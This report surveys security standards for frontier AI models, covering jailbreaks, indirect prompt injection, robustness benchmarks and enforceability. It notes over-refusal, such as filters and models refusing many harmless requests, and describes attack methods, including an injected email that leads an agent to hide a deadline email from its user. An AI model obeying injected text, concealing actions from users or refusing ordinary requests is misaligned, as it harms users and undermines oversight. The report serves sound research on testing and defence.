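# Security standards for frontier AI models: what they require and whether they can be enforced

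## What is adversarial robustness, and what makes a standard enforceable?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI model and its safeguards work as intended when someone is deliberately trying to make them fail. The term comes from machine-learning research, where for years it mostly concerned image classifiers that could be fooled by changing a few pixels. It now matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer to the public. These models can write software, explain laboratory methods and find security flaws, and some of the information they can provide would help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train them to withhold that kind of help, and a robust model continues to withhold it when a determined user tries many different ways to get it.

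Many documents now set out how robust a model should be, and many of them use the word "standard". What they require is a separate question from whether anyone can make a developer comply.

### How developers protect a deployed model

Developers layer their safeguards because they do not trust any one of them to hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, describes the main safeguards in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice.

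Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline and rewards it for declining them. The model then tends to refuse such requests wherever it runs, but anyone who can retrain it can remove this tendency.

A filter sits outside the model and is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model used only to spot dangerous text. One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. An answer can look harmless to a filter that has not seen the question, a weakness that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe from Anthropic's own testing in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They replaced the input filter with an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the question. To reduce computation, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more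 accurate classifier that needs more computation. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while the previous generation had refused 0.38%.

Monitoring works more slowly. The developer keeps records of use, looks for patterns of abuse and closes accounts. With access limits, the developer controls who may use which abilities, for example by checking users' identities or releasing a model to a small group first.

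Anthropic uses all four layers on its model Claude Fable 5, and its account of them shows how they depend on one another. Professional security testers need help with break-in techniques that criminals also want. Anthropic blocks such requests for everyone until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust, so a strict filter substitutes for a missing access control. It also sets the filter to block some plainly harmless requests, a "safety margin" that lets fewer dangerous ones through. Part of a model's robustness therefore comes from wrongly refusing ordinary users, which is one reason developers do not make every filter as strict as possible.

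### How attackers get round the safeguards

A jailbreak is an input technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. As a trivial example, suppose a newspaper's chatbot will discuss the crossword but must not give away answers. A reader asks for an answer, and the chatbot refuses. She then jailbreaks it by asking for a short story in which a character completes the puzzle, and the story contains the answer.

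The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives two reasons why jailbreaks work. First, a model can handle more kinds of text than its safety training covered, so it understands some requests that are unlike anything it learned to refuse. Second, its training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, as when the crossword chatbot writes a story on request.

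If the same story request worked on most clues in most puzzles, it would be a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons or hacking. Developers worry about these more than one-off successes because they save an attacker from starting over with each question. The cut-off varies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) counts a technique as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while Cunningham and colleagues require only a majority of the target questions. A technique that worked on six requests in ten would be universal by the second definition but not the first, so "no universal jailbreak found" means little until the tester states the cut-off.

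According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting work in April 2026. The institute was red teaming, which means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. Anthropic's newer classifiers held up longer. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on them, and no single attack drew answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did break an intermediate version of the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

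A jailbreak can also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on an older model, Claude Opus 4, using a set of hard science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Two jailbreaks can therefore both get past a model's safeguards but give the attacker help of very different quality, and any pass mark for robustness has to take that into account.

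Prompt injection has a different attacker and usually a different victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. NIST defines prompt injection more broadly, to include some instructions that the user types, and calls the hidden kind "indirect prompt injection". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has put invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, so the recruiter gets a bad shortlist despite having done nothing wrong.

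David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever completely fix this vulnerability. His title compares it to an old attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers solved that problem by making the database treat typed text strictly as data. A language model has no such division, because it receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He advises assuming that the model can be fooled and restricting what it can do. For example, a model that reads strangers' emails should have no more powers than the strangers have. Much of that work falls to whoever builds the application, so a standard that binds only the model's developer would address only part of the problem.

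### Robustness is not the same as weight security

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the file that contains them and enough computing power can run the model. Model-weight security means protecting this file from theft. A developer can be good at this and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak, or the reverse.

Robustness does depend on preventing theft, because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and can retrain it to stop refusing. Anyone who downloads a model whose developer chose to publish the weights can do the same.

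The word "security" can mean protection against theft, misuse, or both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* uses it for both. FAR.AI's "AI Security Leaderboard" ranks models by their resistance to jailbreaks, whereas the "SL5 Standard for AI Security", a draft from a non-profit task force, is mostly about spies and thieves.

"SL5" refers to a scale that RAND (2024), a US research organisation, proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system could probably stop:

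| Level | Attackers |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and the developer's own disgruntled staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND built the scale from interviews with some thirty experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight and a network cut off from the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The scale doesn't cover misuse of a model through its normal public interface. It does include a few robustness measures, such as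 training a model on hostile inputs, presumably because some of the 38 ways to steal weights involve prompting the model.

RAND described its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", but others have built on them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out facility, staffing and hardware rules that would let a developer reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Their text is a non-binding preliminary draft, version 0.1. They do ask developers to screen incoming data for jailbreak attempts, but acknowledge that reliable detection is still an unsolved research problem. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the same approach to protecting research know-how, which again is unrelated to how a deployed model answers a hostile user.

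### Five things that people call a standard

Writers on AI use "standard" for at least five kinds of document, which differ in who issues them and in whether developers must follow them.

| Kind | Who issues it | Must a developer follow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Anyone: a university, a non-profit, a company | No |
| Company framework | The developer itself | No, unless a law or contract holds it to its own policy |
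| Technical standard | A recognised standards body, such as ISO or Europe's ETSI | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Code of practice (in EU law) | Outside experts draft it and EU authorities approve it | No, but following it is a way to show compliance with duties that do bind |
| Statute | A legislature | Yes, if the developer falls within its scope |

A benchmark is a fixed test that gives models comparable scores. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark. The "standard" in its title is a way of measuring, and it doesn't require developers to reach any particular score. FAR.AI's "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" does set a minimum, naming attacks that every frontier model should withstand. But FAR.AI is a research non-profit with no power over the companies whose models it tests, so this minimum is a proposal.

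Company frameworks are policies that state which capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do about them. Most work in two steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under rules it wrote itself.

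A document can move between these categories. A voluntary technical standard can acquire legal force with its text unchanged if a statute requires compliance with it or a customer writes it into a contract. The European Union does this formally through harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these standards and cites them in the EU's Official Journal, after which a company that follows one is legally presumed to have complied with the law. A company may choose another route, but then it has to prove that it complies. It is therefore more useful to ask what would happen to a developer that ignored a document than to rely on the document's label.

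### The four-part test

A standard is enforceable if it has all of the following:

1. A definite requirement. A developer could fail it, and two competent assessors would agree on whether it had.
2. A legal duty. A statute, regulation or contract obliges the developer to meet the requirement.
3. Outside verification. Someone other than the developer checks.
4. A sanction. Failure costs the developer something, such as a fine or the right to sell.

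The list is close to the four elements that *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws from security rules in other industries. A contract counts as a legal duty here because a court can enforce it, though it binds only those who sign.

A definite requirement for robustness is hard to write. No defence is perfect, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge about their own, so no developer could meet a rule that a model must resist every jailbreak. If the rule instead required "appropriate" safeguards, hardly any developer would fail it. A workable requirement has to specify how much resistance is enough. It could require, for instance, that a given team with given tools and a given number of hours finds no technique that works on more than a certain share of harmful requests (the attack success rate). The field has not agreed on what these figures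 should be. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the observation that there is "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards work.

Aircraft certification easily passes the test. A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the government's approval of the design, before a new airliner can enter service in the United States. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, published by Counsel Stack, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one only when it finds that the aircraft meets the regulations and minimum standards. The detailed rules, in the government's eCFR, require the manufacturer to show that it has complied with every applicable requirement and to tell the FAA how it has shown this. The FAA then examines the design and makes its own finding once the tests and inspections are complete. The sanction requires no court case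 or fine, because a manufacturer that fails cannot sell the airliner.

Payment-card security is a messier case, but perhaps a closer parallel to AI, because it developed without its own statute. Any business that stores, processes or transmits card details is expected to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Some of its requirements are quite specific. For example, a shop must not keep a card's three-digit security code after a payment has gone through. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard, but Visa, Mastercard and the other card brands enforce it through the contracts that let a business take cards. *PCI DSS and card brands* calls the result a "private regulatory system" that a company can hardly avoid if it wants to trade. The card brands also decide who must verify compliance and how. Large merchants bring in an outside assessor, while many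 small ones assess themselves by questionnaire, so the third part of the test holds only for some businesses. PYMNTS's *Beyond The Buzzword* describes the sanctions as fines and the loss of card privileges.

A large merchant, then, formally faces all four parts, but the scheme still has not worked well. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (December 2025) compares PCI DSS with American health-privacy law and the EU's data-protection and cybersecurity rules.

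## How is a model's resistance to attack measured?

A pass mark for robustness needs a quantity that testers can measure. The usual one is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ total attempts

If a tester tries 200 jailbreaks on a model and 6 of them get the harmful answer, the attack success rate is 3%. The rate depends on which harmful requests and attacks the tester uses, how they count the tries, and who or what judges the answers.

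Developers guard some subjects more closely than others. A model might reveal almost nothing about nerve agents but a good deal about tax fraud, so its average score depends on how many requests of each kind the test includes.

The choice of attack matters at least as much. Some testers send one prepared prompt and stop, while others hold a conversation and change their approach when the model refuses. The networking and security company Cisco (2026) tried both on 15 commercial models. Single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and conversations between 8% and 88%. Models that resisted one kind of attack did not reliably resist the other. The difference between a model's two rates ranged from 35 percentage points in one direction, for Amazon's Nova Lite, to 55 in the other, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

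An attack success rate also depends on which tries are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several developers and with British and American government testers. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers divide successes by attempts to get a rate of 3.2%, but dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

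Measured resistance also depends on the judge, which is usually another language model because large tests produce too many answers for people to label. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, compared five candidate judges on answers with known correct labels. One candidate labeled 85% of the harmful answers harmless. Another made that mistake on only 11% of them, but labeled 76% of the harmless answers harmful. The judge they chose missed 17.1% of harmful answers and labeled 29.7% of harmless ones harmful. At that second error rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail nearly three times in ten.

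A plain success rate also ignores how useful each answer is, a gap that severity scales for individual jailbreaks try to fill.

### The main benchmarks in late 2026

The five benchmarks below differ in these choices. All are in use or still available, and none has a pass mark.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, has a jailbreak benchmark. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the organisations whose staff have taken part in its working group. The benchmark starts with 1,200 risky prompts in twelve categories. Testers send each one plainly, then disguise it with techniques such as role play, misdirection, encoding or translation. The main score, the "Resilience Gap", is the share of safe answers without the attacks minus the share with them. In an example from MLCommons, a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of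 20 points. A gap can also be small because the model was often unsafe even without the attacks. A model that gave safe answers 40% of the time without them and 35% with them would have a gap of just 5 points.

In MLCommons' October 2025 results, text models' scores fell by an average of 19.81 points under attack. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* shows that 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade for jailbreak resistance than for ordinary safety, and that none did better than "Good" under attack. The grades are relative to a reference model. A system is graded "Good" if its rate of harmful answers is between half and one and a half times the reference model's. That range is roughly 8% to 23%, so a system that gives harmful answers to a fifth of the attacks could still be graded "Good".

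A buyer or regulator also cannot learn anything about a particular frontier model from these results. Goel and colleagues explain that while a benchmark is in development, MLCommons tests only models with published weights and keeps their names out of the results. Version 0.7 followed in February 2026, but it contains a method for classifying attacks and no new scores, and MLCommons (2026) says it is "not a Benchmark release". MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0, with a public leaderboard of named systems, in the first quarter of 2026. In June its website still listed v0.5, which MLCommons itself describes as a draft, as the jailbreak benchmark.

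**Gray Swan's tracker.** Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does name models, and its results are much more recent. Two of its 17 benchmarks use jailbreaks, some in one message and some over a conversation, to seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The score is the chance of a break within one attempt, and 54 models have one. These are from November 2026:

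| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The only guidance on reading the scores is "lower is better". Gray Swan is an outside tester, but it has a commercial interest, since its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red teaming and safety training to the kind of company it scores.

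**FORTRESS.** A model can score well on any of these tests by refusing nearly everything, including harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* measures this over-refusal alongside risk. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, had experts write roughly a thousand adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime. The public set pairs each of its 500 prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to commit a crime might be paired with a request for the history of a similar crime.

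Three language models judge each response to a harmful prompt by answering four to seven yes-or-no questions about what the response reveals. If a majority of the judges answer "yes" to two questions out of five, the response scores 40. The model's risk score is the average over all the prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 13.43, Gemini 4 Neon scores 14.24, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 15.60.

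Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, has a risk score of 12.96, slightly better than any of those three, but it refused 21% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 has a somewhat worse risk score, 16.01, but refused only 7%. The paired score matters because a rule that limited risk alone would favour Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many users would find o3 more useful.

However, Scale AI's scoring has a loophole. If a developer's outer filter blocks a harmful prompt before the model can respond, Scale AI records a risk score of zero. If the filter blocks a harmless prompt, Scale AI does not count it as a refusal. A developer whose filter blocked everything would therefore get a perfect result on both measures.

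**The Artificial Analysis Safety Index.** Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced this index in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations into one score, including the firm's own version of FORTRESS and a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

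The index ranks 56 models without passing or failing any. It includes only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids arguments over what a model should refuse. Only part of it concerns resistance to attack, so it measures good judgement about requests as much as robustness. The firm plans to add more sophisticated attack techniques later.

**Indirect Prompt Injection.** Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest that tested agents, which are models that operate software for a user, in 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a hostile message tells the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply gave the user no sign of it.

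Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for this kind of attack because participants could see the whole conversation before writing the attack, and real attackers rarely can.

Anthropic uses a version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the company's July 2026 results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic helped develop the benchmark and published the comparison, so it is not a neutral source on its rivals' results. Gray Swan was adding results from version 2.0 in December.

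### What a small success rate means over many attempts

A success rate of one or two per cent sounds low, but a real attacker can try again. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In Gray Swan's tracker, *p* for chemical misuse is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. By the formula, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and about a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

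Real attempts are not independent, though. Some combinations of request and attack are much more likely to work than others, and an average doesn't show this. At the extreme, a rate of 1.4% could mean that 1.4% of the combinations always work and the rest never do. Someone who repeated one combination 50 times would then still have only a 1.4% chance of success. For an attacker who only repeats the same attempt, the true chance is between 1.4% and 51%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better, and one whose account the developer closes after ten tries would do worse.

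Tests with repeated attempts show how large the error can be. The table compares the formula with measured results for prompt injection. Schneier quotes the figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports those for Opus 4.5, which come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that used especially strong attacks.

| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Formula predicts | Measured |
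| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overstates the danger each time, but the rate for one try understates it by far more.

Skill also varies enormously between attackers. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance of success, a person who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the others presumably gave up early, but the overall rate is probably still a poor estimate of a typical participant's chance of success per attempt, and a worse estimate of an expert's.

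The formula is still useful for choosing a threshold. A pass mark of "under 2% per attempt" could give an attacker up to a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a limit of about 0.1% per attempt. A sensible rule would set the number of tries and the acceptable chance of any success among them, and testers would measure that chance directly instead of calculating it from a single try. The rule would also have to specify whether the developer may close the tester's account partway through, as it might with a real attacker.

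### Why scores from different benchmarks are not comparable

On Gray Swan's test of chemical misuse, Gemini 4 Neon is about four times as easy to break as GPT-6.2 Astra. On FORTRESS, the two score less than one point apart, and their margins of error overlap. Both results could be right, because FORTRESS covers a wider range of crimes and measures the average amount of harmful detail in an answer. A FORTRESS score of 13.43 therefore does not mean that 13% of attacks succeeded, and comparing it with Gray Swan's 1.4% does not show how much harder one benchmark is than the other.

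Two tests can rank the same models in opposite order. OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Luna the most robust. In Anthropic's published results, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, which makes Luna the weakest.

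A test may also cover the model alone or the whole product. Attacks on one of Anthropic's browser agents succeeded 31.5% of the time without its additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Either figure could accurately be reported as the attack success rate. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, which may include filters, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This reasonably imitates what an attacker would face, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. However, filters may improve the closed models' scores but not the open-weight models'.

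Developers report their results in ways that are hard to compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a robustness score out of 1, where higher is better, while Anthropic gave attack success rates, where lower is better, and Google published no benchmark for prompt injection. Outside testers also use different measures. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by how much a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker.

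### Why fixed public attacks flatter a model

Running the same published attacks on every model would be the simplest way to make scores comparable. However, developers can train a model to recognise those attacks, which raises its score even if a slightly different attack still works. Because attackers can change their methods, the score becomes a less and less reliable measure of what they could achieve.

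MLCommons' benchmark is exposed to this problem because version 0.5 used widely known attack techniques, although MLCommons kept the exact prompts secret. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, warn that famous styles of jailbreak tend to dominate test sets, while less visible ones, such as disguising a request in code, get too little attention. Developers can then fit their defences to the familiar styles. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues propose classifying attacks by how they work and sampling every class. This would improve coverage, but it would not help against attacks that nobody has classified yet, and the method excludes multi-turn conversations and prompt injection.

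Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier research in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily got past systems with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A benchmark can also become less useful when models come close to the best possible score, because testers cannot tell from the score whether the model has become very robust or the attacks have become outdated. TechFeed reported that Anthropic replaced its previous prompt-injection benchmark because Claude models had reached that point.

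Private tests and fresh attackers reduce the problem, but both make a score harder to check. If nobody outside Gray Swan can see the test items, a developer that does badly cannot easily show that an item was unfair or that the judge was wrong. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but only a small set of attacks. They gave developers the attacks on their own models and shared the full data with the British and American government institutes. A regulator could similarly keep the live attacks secret while letting a second assessor repeat the test.

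They also hope to refresh the contest every quarter. That would keep it difficult, but an unchanged model could then pass one quarter and fail the next. A regulator would have to decide whether the developer had broken the rule when only the contest had changed.

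## Is there an agreed minimum level of resistance?

Developers, governments and researchers have not agreed on a minimum level of resistance for deployed models. The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, comes closest to setting one. FAR.AI published it in July 2026 with test results for four companies' models. GovAI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute have each proposed ways to judge safeguards, but neither has specified a minimum level.

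### What FAR.AI's standard requires

It is hard to say how robust a model should be, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Leaderboard* that a minimum is much easier to set. Some developers already use publicly described defences that stop common attacks, so it is reasonable to expect other developers to stop those attacks too.

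One proposed rule is that no known or easily found combination of attacks from a list of common ones should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The weapons are chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive. "Help" means specific, usable guidance, so a vague or hedged answer doesn't count.

A model that fails is worse defended than its competitors, which stop the same attacks, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks that aren't on the list. The rule also ties the minimum to whatever the best-defended companies currently do. The minimum can rise as they improve, and FAR.AI plans to revise it, but it can't be used to judge whether even those companies' safeguards are good enough for models this capable.

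On its own, the rule would fail the first part of the four-part test, because two competent assessors could easily disagree about what "readily discoverable" means or when an attack works "reliably". FAR.AI's test procedure provides the missing numbers.

### How FAR.AI tests a model

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. It rewrote most of them because developers tend to block the exact wording of widely shared attacks. Twenty-three of the blocks can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the other 44 modify or add to an attack. The 67 blocks form more than 100 million valid combinations, of which FAR.AI tested 1,500. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 from blocks that tend to work.

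Each combination can be used with any of 360 harmful requests, called "attacker goals", with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that are dangerous whatever reason the user gives, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half state a harmful purpose openly.

Trying every combination with every request on four models would take more than two million attempts. FAR.AI instead narrowed the field in three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

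1. It tried each combination on 8 requests and kept those that worked on at least 4.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 different requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. Any that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The cut-off is not yet precise enough to use as a rule. Timm and colleagues give it as "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another, so a technique that worked on 54 of 72 requests, exactly 75%, would count only under the second wording. A technique that worked on 53 would not count under either, although it would still be very useful to an attacker.

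An answer counted as a success only if three automated checks found that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject, and contained at least half of the harmful details FAR.AI had listed for that request. When FAR.AI compared these checks with human judgements of 600 answers, it found that they wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

Those misses make the test more lenient than it looks. If they were spread evenly across all jailbreaks, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more universal jailbreaks than they counted, but they found no sign that the errors favoured one model over another.

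### The July 2026 results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

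A combination appears in the table if it was universal in at least one of the five domains. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of random combinations qualified, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 1.8% and 46%. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, so someone who did would probably find more combinations that qualify.

The models differed far less when FAR.AI made the same requests without a jailbreak. It asked each question ten times and counted any harmful answer. Grok 4.5 gave harmful answers to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. A buyer who tried a few dangerous questions on each model would therefore learn very little about how well it resists jailbreaks.

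Anthropic's outer safeguards for Claude Fable 5 blocked every one of these plain requests before the model could answer. OpenAI's outer safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked most of the requests about biology and cyberattacks but almost none about chemical weapons, which the model itself had to refuse. A test of the outer safeguards alone would have rated the two very differently.

Biology was the best-defended domain. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and the expert's combinations produced none for Grok 4.5. This contradicts the claim in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested.

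Biology's good result may be partly due to the automated checks, which missed a third of the successful attacks there. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% and would never count as universal. They probably weren't spread quite so evenly, because FAR.AI did find ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. There is also direct evidence that defences are stronger in biology, since Google's and SpaceXAI's outer safeguards blocked most plain biology requests but none of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks.

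In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave explains why safeguards are more mature in biology than in other areas. Developers started there, their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to mature. He also thinks the line between dangerous and harmless questions is clearer in biology, partly because specialists have written a shared scale for sorting them. With chemical weapons, the sensitive part is manufacturing, and much of that knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. If he is right, the field has to agree on what a model should refuse before it can agree on how firmly the model should refuse.

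Newer models are not always more robust. Grok 4.5 had none of Grok 4.3's ten biology jailbreaks, but it had as many or more in each of the other domains.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies it spent a total of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

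The same sum is impossible for a model with no universal jailbreaks, because it would mean dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues calculate a lower bound instead. Suppose that a share *p* of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random picks include none of them is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

If 0.3% of combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen combinations would all fail would be about 5%, and a higher share would make that chance smaller. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 0.3%. An attacker picking at random would then need more than 330 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak, and testing that many combinations would cost about $14,200.

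This result is weaker than it sounds. The pool has more than 100 million combinations, so even at 0.3%, hundreds of thousands of them could be working jailbreaks. A lucky attacker could also find one on the first try. The bound is $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A simple average has another drawback. An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and many of those that FAR.AI found may be minor variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost to an attacker who screens combinations cheaply and stops at the first one that works:

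expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

The attacker first tries a combination on 8 requests. If it works on at least half, the attacker tests it on 95 more, for a total of 103. The attacker needs that many to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of correctly accepting the stronger one. Screening saves a lot of money because most combinations need fewer attempts. If one combination in ten passed the screen, the attacker would make an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination instead of 103.

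The last term in the formula grows when working combinations are rare. It also grows when they share most of their building blocks, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten unrelated tricks.

| Attacker | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screens first | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | over $14,200 |
| Tests everything in full | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | over $14,200 |

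The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover the four domains other than biology, where their costs are also over $14,200.

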